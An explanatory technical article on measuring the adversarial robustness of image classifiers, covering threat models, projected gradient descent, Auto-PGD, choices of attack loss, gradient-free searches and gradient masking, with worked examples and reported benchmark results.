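# Projected gradient descent and evolution strategies in adversarial robustness evaluation: what each attack optimiser finds and misses

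## What robust accuracy measures and what an attack can prove

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when an adversary alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Much of the research concerns image classifiers and usually reports robustness as robust accuracy, which is the share of test images the model still classifies correctly when an adversary may change each image within a fixed limit. To measure it, an evaluator acts as the adversary and searches for a permitted change to each image that makes the model err. One common search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly computes the direction in which the model's error grows fastest and steps that way. An evolution strategy samples random variations of the image, scores them with the model's outputs and moves towards the better ones. Either search can miss a harmful change, so the reported robust accuracy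 depends on the search as well as the model.

### Images, balls and threat models

An image classifier is a function that takes the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual convention, in which a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, truck and aeroplane, so each photograph is a point in a space of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions.

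An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier err, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network that might correctly label a photograph a tiger cat but label it a bus after a small change to the pixel values. The problem predates deep learning, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently found that gradient-based optimisation produces adversarial examples efficiently.

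The change must be limited, because otherwise an adversary could replace the cat with a picture of a bus. The usual limit is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original. The l-infinity norm measures distance by the largest change to any single number in the image, and the l2 norm by the Euclidean length of the change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets ε to 8/255 (l-infinity) or 0.5 (l2) for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 (l-infinity) for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. These values come from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball.

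Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 numbers move up or down independently by up to eight levels. This makes the l-infinity "ball" a box. Its corners, where every number has moved by the full amount, lie at a Euclidean distance of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 from the original, more than three times the l2 limit of 0.5. The l2 ball also contains images outside the box, such as those in which one number has moved by half its full range. Because each ball contains images that the other excludes, a robustness result for one does not carry over to the other.

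The ball is one part of the threat model, which states what the adversary wants, what it may change and what it knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. Under a typical threat model for CIFAR-10, any wrong class counts as a success, and the adversary may change each colour value by up to 8/255 and has the complete model, including its weights. Giving the adversary the model follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a designer should not count on the attacker's ignorance of the method.

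Real attackers need not keep their changes inside a norm ball. NIST describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls match real threats poorly, but defend their use by arguing that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. Robustness inside the ball is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient.

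### The inner maximisation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. For a perturbation ball of radius ε it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x,\,y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over all such pairs in the data. The perturbation δ ranges over every change that stays within the ball, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the model with parameters θ does worse on the perturbed image. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, max, by finding the point in the ball where the loss is highest. The outer min is the defender's problem of finding parameters that make the loss at those worst points low on average. Adversarial training tackles both problems together by attacking the training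 images at each step and updating the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels. NIST counts it among the most promising defences, though it somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

An evaluator receives a finished model with θ fixed, so they only have to solve the inner problem, once for each test image. A neural network has many nonlinear layers, and its loss over the ball has many local maxima. A search that only climbs will stop at one of them, and the evaluator cannot tell from that point whether a higher one exists elsewhere. If the loss were a concave function of δ, any uphill path would lead to the global maximum. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from random points in the same ball, the local maxima it reached were about as far apart as random points in the ball. These maxima had very similar loss values, which is the main empirical reason for trusting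 PGD, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that no gradient search had found.

Trying every point is infeasible. The l-infinity box around one CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 corners, a number with 925 digits, and an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. No known shortcut works in general. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for these balls, even for a single-layer network. Exact verification is practical only for fairly small models.

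The choice of L also matters, because the point in the ball with the highest cross-entropy need not be misclassified. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. For example, if a ten-class model gives the correct class 20% at one point and each of the others about 9%, the cross-entropy is 1.61 and the classification is still right. If it gives the correct class 45% at another point and a single wrong class 55%, the cross-entropy is only 0.80 but the classification is wrong. An attack that maximised cross-entropy over these two points would return the first and miss the misclassification. The margin loss, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the model errs. A classifier is robust on an image if the maximum margin loss over the ball is below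 zero.

### True and measured robust accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the ball contains no point that the model misclassifies. Measured robust accuracy is the share for which the evaluator's attacks found no such point. Papers tend to use the same name for both. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for instance, defines robust accuracy as accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed step, which is the measured quantity.

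An attack tries only some of the points in the ball, so it can miss failures, but any it finds are real. Measured robust accuracy is therefore never lower than true robust accuracy on the same images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes the attack-based estimate as an upper bound, which a stronger attack might lower. If a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unmodified images and an attack fools it on 400 of those 900, measured robust accuracy is 50%, and the true value could be anything from 0% to 50%. A second attack on the remaining 500 images can lower the measured value or leave it unchanged.

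One misclassified point inside the ball proves that the model is vulnerable on that image. Anyone can check the proof by measuring the distance and running the classifier once, however the attacker found the point. A failed search does not prove that no such point exists. In a discussion of text classifiers, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls a successful attack a witness and recommends reporting a failed one together with the search procedure used. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of.

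Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An adversary who looks for it deliberately may find it at once, but only with a search suited to the model. The standard cautionary example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks, and each found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

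Certification methods can prove that no point in the ball around an input fools the model, which gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that these bounds are often far below the real value, especially when the model was not trained for certification. Most published figures are therefore upper bounds. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 98 models from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. These robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and would fall if a better search found more failures.

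Robust accuracy is an average over images, even when it is measured perfectly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at ε = 4/255 doesn't show how easy the most vulnerable images are to attack. Some of the 10% that fail might fail even at a tenth of that ε.

### Obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap between the true and the measured quantity a name. Their true adversarial risk, L(θ), is the average over the data of the highest loss anywhere in the ball. The surrogate risk, L̂(θ, f), is the average loss at the points that a particular attack f returns. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

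$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, accuracy is one minus risk, so obscurity is measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy.

A high score may then mean that the model has few adversarial examples, or that it has many that this attack does not find, and we can't tell which from the score alone. This problem applied to the attacks of 2018, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) raises it again for today's fixed attack ensembles, which provide no evidence of how close they come to the worst case.

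Obscurity depends on both the model and the attack. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that cleans each image with an autoencoder, a network trained to remove perturbations, before classifying it. On ImageNet at 2/255, the defence kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images made for the undefended classifier. Running PGD on the autoencoder and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%, so the defence had 75 points of obscurity to the first attack and none to the second. PixelDefend, which repairs an image through a long optimisation before classifying it, was harder to attack this way because the gradient nearly vanishes as it passes back through the repair steps. Uesato and colleagues instead used SPSA, a gradient-free search, which reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 75% to 10%.

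Nobody can compute obscurity directly, since that would require the true risk. A stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, which is 65 points for PixelDefend. But Uesato and colleagues observe that obscurity is much easier to reason about in advance than robustness. An evaluator can ask whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them, and can often tell from the design, for instance when the attack relies on gradients and the model contains a step that has no gradient.

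### Gradients, scores and decisions

Attacks differ in the information they use from a model. An attacker with full access can compute gradients, using one backward pass through the network to get the slope of the loss along all 3,072 input dimensions. A score-based attack uses only the output probabilities or logits. It evaluates the model at chosen points, using one query for each, and compares the outputs to decide which way to move. NIST places natural evolution strategies in this class. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original, keeping only those that stay misclassified. On their CIFAR-10 network, it came as close to the original images as the best of three gradient-based attacks. An attacker without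 access to the model can also craft examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target model.

Gradients, scores and labels each fail an attack under different conditions. Brendel and colleagues explain that non-differentiable components stop gradient attacks, while randomness inside the model or a plateau in the loss around the image makes the estimates in score-based attacks unreliable. Labels are harder to corrupt, but they carry so little information that the search needs many more queries.

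Someone with the gradients also has the scores and the labels, and can still benefit from a search that uses only those, because a gradient describes the loss only in an infinitesimally small region around the current point. Suppose a model rounds every colour value to a coarse grid before classifying. The gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, yet a change of a few levels can push a value over a rounding threshold and alter the answer. An evolution strategy can detect that change because it compares points a finite distance apart. The same may hold to a lesser degree on any loss surface rough enough for the local slope to mislead. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, report that a search not based on gradient descent found robust accuracy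 similar to PGD's on some models and significantly lower on others.

Comparing PGD with a gradient-free search also tests PGD. Because PGD has more information, it should do better, both on average and on nearly every image. When a gradient-free search succeeds where PGD has failed, Carlini and colleagues take this as strong evidence of gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

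The second search takes a lot of computation and may find almost nothing new. Carlini and colleagues put white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 100 to 1,000 iterations and considered 100,000 queries unremarkable for a black-box attack, although NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They took this as support for the view that PGD is close to the best available attack on such a network, but called the evidence "far from conclusive".

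## Running projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) tries to solve the inner maximisation by repeatedly taking small uphill steps on the loss. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. It is called descent because Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss. An evaluator has to choose a step size, a number of iterations, a number of restarts and a loss. Of these, the loss has usually mattered most on published models.

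### The algorithm

For an image x with correct label y, one run goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting point. The usual choice adds to every colour value a random number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Some evaluators start from x itself.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, holding the network's weights fixed.
3. Take a step of size α uphill. For an l-infinity ball, move every value by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient. For an l2 ball, divide the gradient by its Euclidean length and move by α along the result.
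4. Project back into the ball. For l-infinity, cut each value's total change back to between −ε and ε. For l2, if the total change is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
5. Clip every colour value to the valid range from 0 to 1.
6. Run the classifier on the new point. If it errs, save the point and stop. If not, keep the point when its loss is the highest so far.
7. Go back to line 2 until the iterations run out.

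With Π standing for lines 4 and 5, the two updates are:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)\qquad (l_\infty)$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\|_2}\Big)\qquad (l_2)$$

In the l-infinity case, lines 4 and 5 together give the nearest allowed image, as Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. In the l2 case, shrinking and then clipping may not give the nearest allowed image, but the result is still allowed because clipping never moves a value further from the original.

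Line 6 is easy to leave out. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard PGD code in three common attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) runs every iteration without checking whether the model already misclassifies the image. This wastes time and can lose a successful attack, because a later step may raise the cross-entropy yet move the image back to a point that the model classifies correctly.

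Line 3 uses the sign of the gradient because of the shape of the ball. If the loss is locally linear, the sign step raises it the most among all changes that move no value by more than α, and the normalised gradient does the same among all changes of Euclidean length α. The sign step does not depend on the size of each slope, so a value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Tao and colleagues show that the sign step equals an ordinary gradient step in which each value has its own step size, α divided by the absolute size of its current gradient. The steps therefore do not shrink as the run nears a maximum, and the method may fail to converge even on a convex problem. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single sign step of size ε from the original image.

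### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels, changed by d₁ and d₂, and the true class leads the strongest wrong class by a margin of 0.30 − 2d₁ + d₂. The classifier errs when the margin falls below zero. The margin loss is the negative of the margin, so its gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, and the sign step always raises the first pixel and lowers the second. The attack starts from d₁ = d₂ = 0 with ε = 0.12 and α = 0.05, and both pixels are far enough from 0 and 1 that clipping has no effect.

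| Step | Change before projection | Change after projection | Margin of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.05, −0.05) | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.10, −0.10) | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.00 |
| 3 | (0.15, −0.15) | (0.12, −0.12) | −0.06 |

The second step produces a tie. The third step leaves the box, and projection moves it back to the corner, where the classifier makes an error. Because the margin is linear, this corner is the worst point in the box, and a fourth step would end there again. Every other starting point leads to the same corner. Starting from the opposite corner takes five steps, because each pixel has to move 0.24.

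In an l2 ball of the same radius, the normalised step is 0.05 × (0.894, −0.447). The first two steps reduce the margin from 0.30 to 0.19 and then 0.08. The third step leaves the ball, so projection shrinks the total perturbation to length 0.12, giving a margin of 0.03. No point in the ball has a lower margin, so the classifier is robust on this image under the l2 threat model but vulnerable under the other.

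In a real network, the gradient changes from point to point, so its signs can flip during a run. The corner or face where the run ends depends on where it started.

### Step size, iterations and restarts

Together, the steps must be long enough to cross the ball. In the example, ten steps of 0.01 would end at (0.10, −0.10) with a tie, while one FGSM step of 0.12 would succeed. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports the same problem on cybersecurity classifiers that take tabular data. PGD was weaker than FGSM with a step of 0.01 and overtook it only once the step reached about 0.05.

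A step size of ε/4 is a common compromise. Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, with steps of 2/255 in a ball of 8/255. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum (which carries over part of the previous step). Steps of ε/4 with momentum gave the lowest robust accuracy most often. Steps of 2ε gave the lowest accuracy mainly on models with misleading gradients.

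The first few iterations bring most of the gain. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, and they warn against judging an attack's strength by its iteration count. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* found that the loss also levelled off within 20 steps of size ε/4 on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The average loss curves looked alike for adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies, so a flat curve shows little beyond the fact that the loss has stopped rising.

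Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 iterations on each image for twelve models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Successful attacks took a median of two or three iterations. The last few successes can take far longer, so some evaluators still recommend 1,000 iterations or more. Stopping early raises measured accuracy only modestly on current models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the iterations from 100 to 40 and left out one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, and its accuracies were about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's.

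Restarts guard against an unlucky starting point. The evaluator counts an image as robust only if every run fails. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% robust accuracy after one 40-step run and 90.4% after twenty. With 100 steps per run, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%.

Those twenty runs also take twenty times as much computation. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) divided a fixed total of 100 iterations into one, two or five runs of their PGD variant. One long run was the strongest attack on all six models, and five short runs left accuracy 0.23 to 0.46 points higher. It therefore makes sense to lengthen the run until the loss levels off and use only the remaining iterations for restarts.

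### The choice of loss

PGD needs a loss that it can increase by following the gradient, and that loss should be highest where the classifier errs. The table gives five losses for a classifier with logits z and probabilities p. The subscript y denotes the true class, t denotes a chosen wrong class, and "max" denotes the wrong class with the highest logit. π₁, π₂ and so on are all the classes in descending order of logit. The last two columns show each loss for logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is the true one, and for the same logits multiplied by ten.

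| Loss | Formula | Logits 4, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 40, 30, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 0.36 | 0.00005 |
| Margin | z_max − z_y | −1 | −10 |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (z_max − z_y) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃) | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Targeted DLR, t = second class | (z_t − z_y) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2) | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Probability margin | p_max − p_y | −0.44 | −0.9999 |

Maximising cross-entropy lowers the true logit and raises every wrong logit in proportion to its probability. This spreads the increase over all the wrong classes, although only one has to exceed the true class. Carlini and Wagner's attacks popularised the margin loss, which raises only the highest wrong logit and lowers the true one.

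Multiplying the logits by ten changes no decision in the ball, but it brings the cross-entropy and its gradient near zero, which is one way PGD fails. Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to be unaffected by this scaling. It divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which cancels the scale and also favours points where the top two classes are close together and far above the third.

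An untargeted loss follows whichever wrong class currently leads, so a run can commit early to a class that never overtakes the true one. A targeted loss fixes the class t in advance. Gowal and colleagues proposed running PGD against several targets in turn in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). In principle nothing is lost by splitting the problem up this way, because the highest margin over the whole ball is the largest of the highest margins for the separate classes:

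$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{t\neq y}\,(z_t-z_y)\;=\;\max_{t\neq y}\,\max_{\delta}\,(z_t-z_y)$$

Computation grows with the number of targets. Trying every wrong class is practical on CIFAR-10, which has nine, but ImageNet has 999. Croce and Hein use the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, their targeted DLR attack gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models. The gap was between one and four points on most of the CIFAR-10 models, but on one it reached 12.5 points, with accuracy falling from 48.41% to 35.93%. The comparison somewhat favours targeting, because the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five. On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine models.

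### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein also replaced the fixed step with a rule that adjusts it during the run. Their attack, Auto-PGD, leaves the evaluator to choose only the loss and the number of iterations. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD point z and then mixes in the previous move:

$$z^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\eta^{k}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^{k})+0.25\,(x^{k}-x^{k-1})\big)$$

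The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the box. A sign step of this length from any point inside the box moves every value with a nonzero gradient past the boundary, and projection returns the point to a corner. The early iterations therefore range across the whole box, though momentum damps the jumps.

At set checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step halves if either of two conditions holds:

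- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Between iterations 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps have to succeed for the step to stay as it is.
- The step did not halve at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step, the run continues from the best point found so far, because shorter steps keep the search close to where it starts. If the step halved at every checkpoint, it would be ε/64 by iteration 93. Since the checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of iterations, a longer run spends more iterations exploring. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

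In 2020 Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) at equal budgets on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The next table compares Auto-PGD's average robust accuracy with that of the strongest single version, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4.

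| Loss | PGD, momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 0.84 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 0.96 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 1.94 |

The choice of loss affected the result more than the choice of step. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered the average by more than four points, while the adaptive step lowered it by one or two. The margin loss and DLR were close on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

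Many of those 43 models had defences that obscure gradients, and the adaptive step size matters less on today's leading models. Xie and colleagues ran both methods for 100 steps with cross-entropy on ten top CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Model accuracy was 0 to 0.37 percentage points lower under Auto-PGD than under ordinary PGD. On seven of the ten models, switching ordinary PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 points.

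### Cycling

Auto-PGD's second condition exists because a fixed step can trap PGD in a cycle. Suppose the true class's margin is |d − 0.02|, where d is the change to one pixel, and the step is 0.05. A run that starts at 0 overshoots the best value, 0.02, and lands at 0.05, then moves back to 0 and repeats. A step half as long would reach 0.025, much closer to the best value. This is a simple case of the non-convergence that Tao and colleagues describe.

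Doldo and colleagues found that such cycles are common on the surface of the l-infinity ball, often alternating between two points and sometimes among four or more. Plain PGD has no momentum and no randomness after its start, so once it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path. Their version stores a short code (a hash) for each point and stops at the first repeat. On all twelve models, it gave exactly the same robust accuracy as the full 1,000 iterations with up to 96% fewer iterations, though the reduction was less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 models. On eight of the twelve, the median failed run had begun repeating within 90 iterations, so the remaining 910 could not have found anything new.

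Stopping early doesn't strengthen the attack by itself, but the saved iterations can be used for restarts. When Doldo and colleagues restarted from a new random point after each cycle, within a total of 500 iterations, accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR models.

They also conclude that fixed-step PGD is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD, but their numbers are hard to accept. For Carmon and colleagues' widely tested CIFAR-10 network, they report 62.02% accuracy under PGD and 69.35% under Auto-PGD with five restarts. Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% on that network with a single Auto-PGD run, using the same loss and ε. Every failure an attack finds is real, so Croce and Hein's lower figure is closer to the network's true robust accuracy. Something in the newer setup probably weakened Auto-PGD.

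### How close PGD comes to the maximum

The best evidence for PGD is the restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which widely separated local maxima had very similar losses. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and, for each image, ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball until each run's loss levelled off. They did this on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The final losses had no outliers and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

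The perturbations at the end points were nearly orthogonal. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, which confirms that they were separate maxima, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain a great many maxima of nearly equal height, so a search that reaches any of them would find a loss close to the highest in the ball.

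From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every such "first-order" attack. They cautioned that isolated, much higher maxima might still exist. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches one, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead PGD to one. A space of 3,072 dimensions could still contain many such maxima, and a search that moves differently might reach them.

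Croce and Hein's later measurements on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues support the latter's findings. The network's accuracy was 44.75% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 44.28% under the nine-target DLR version, and 44.04% under all four AutoAttack attacks together. Six years of better attacks may have lowered such figures slightly, but the first-order search was already nearly as effective as everything else available.

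In the same table, Auto-PGD, which uses only gradients, left one network with 64.42% accuracy when it maximised cross-entropy and 37.29% when it maximised targeted DLR. This contradicts the inference that a network robust to PGD is robust to all first-order attacks, at least when PGD maximises cross-entropy, because a search can come close to the highest cross-entropy in the ball and still miss the misclassified points. The conjecture about maxima could still hold, because it concerns only how high one particular loss can go.

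### Losses that track the decision

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this on individual images and calls the resulting points "high-loss non-adversarial examples". In one case, PGD ended at a correctly classified point with a cross-entropy of 1.196, while another attack found a misclassified point in the same ball with a cross-entropy of 1.057.

They then looked for the pattern on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On each of the three networks they report in detail, Carlini and Wagner's margin-loss attack succeeded on 190 to 202 images where PGD failed, even though PGD reached a higher cross-entropy on those images, by about 0.1 on average. Overall, they estimate that this happens on 1.5% to 3% of images. More restarts with the same loss would not reliably help, since each would still maximise cross-entropy.

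One remedy is to climb the difference between the two probabilities that decide the outcome. This is the probability margin in the table of losses, which Xie and colleagues introduced. Its gradient is a weighted sum:

$$\nabla(p_{\max}-p_y)=p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y)+p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max})$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, which lowers the true class's score. The second raises the score of the strongest wrong class and gains weight as that class becomes more probable. The loss therefore behaves like cross-entropy while the model is confident and more like a targeted attack as the decision gets close. Unlike DLR, it is sensitive to the scale of the logits, because both terms vanish when the model is almost certain.

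On 29 leaderboard models, PGD and Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more with this loss than with the best of cross-entropy, margin and DLR. The gain was largest on ImageNet, averaging 1.22 points. The full attack also follows the gradient of only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, and smoothly reduces the step size from 2ε towards zero in each stage. It lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.22 points more than the strongest existing single attack on each model. Its results were within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on every model, and it took about 3% as long to run.

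That speed allowed Xie and colleagues to attack a million images they selected from a collection of captioned web pictures. Because these pictures have no ImageNet labels, the researchers measured the share of images on which a model kept its original prediction under attack, right or wrong. For five leading ImageNet models, this share was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on the web pictures. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar subject matter, since many of the web pictures show things outside the ImageNet classes.

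The choice of loss also mattered more there. Models kept their predictions on 3.56 to 11.86 percentage points fewer pictures under the new attack than under PGD with cross-entropy, both run for 100 steps. Most of the largest gap came from using cross-entropy instead of the ordinary margin loss. On a sample of 10,000 of the pictures, the model with that gap kept its prediction on 29.46% under cross-entropy, 19.06% under the ordinary margin loss and 17.40% under the new attack.

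Liu and colleagues aim at the same difference of probabilities but argue that climbing it directly tends to end in poor local maxima. Their attack, SDM (sequential difference maximisation), splits the work into stages, each of which starts where the last one ended. The first stage only lowers the probability of the true class. Each later stage n uses a ratio, which as long as the classification is still right comes to

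$$\frac{p_{\max}-p_y}{p_{\max}-p_{(n)}}$$

where p₍ₙ₎ is the n-th largest probability (a tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero). Raising this ratio closes the gap to the true class and also pushes the n-th class down, which leaves more probability for the strongest wrong class. With 100 steps, SDM runs two cycles of five stages with ten steps in each.

The size of SDM's gain depends on which attack it replaces. Liu and colleagues report attack success rates that include images the model already got wrong, so a gain in success rate equals a fall in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM gained an average of 4.5 to 5.3 points over PGD and 3.9 to 4.6 over Auto-PGD, depending on the dataset and architecture. The average gain over Carlini and Wagner's margin-loss attack was only 1.4 to 1.8 points. The gain also depends on how the model was trained. SDM gained 2.2 points over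 PGD on a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, and about 6 on three networks with newer training methods.

On six ImageNet models, the average gain was 1.7 points over PGD and 1.2 over Auto-PGD. On the CIFAR datasets, SDM's success rate was on average 0.25 points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. Liu and colleagues did not test SDM against the probability margin attack, so how the two compare is unknown. An evaluator who already runs Auto-PGD with targeted DLR should expect either method to save a lot of time but add little to the success rate.

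## How projected gradient descent fails and how to tell

PGD misses an adversarial example either because gradient masking leaves it no useful direction or because the attack makes poor use of a good gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three kinds of masking that follow from a defence's design, which they call obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because an operation has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary because the model behaves randomly. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. Training can also produce a network that masks its gradients, and sometimes limited numerical precision alone is enough to mask them.

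### Vanishing gradients

In terms of the logits z, the cross-entropy for true class y is

$$L=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to a logit is that class's probability, and the probabilities add up to one, so the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

When the model is almost certain of the true class, the probabilities of the other classes are close to zero, which makes the gradient close to zero too, however steeply the logits change. The l-infinity attack can still proceed with a small gradient because its sign step ignores the gradient's size. It stops when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the pixels don't move.

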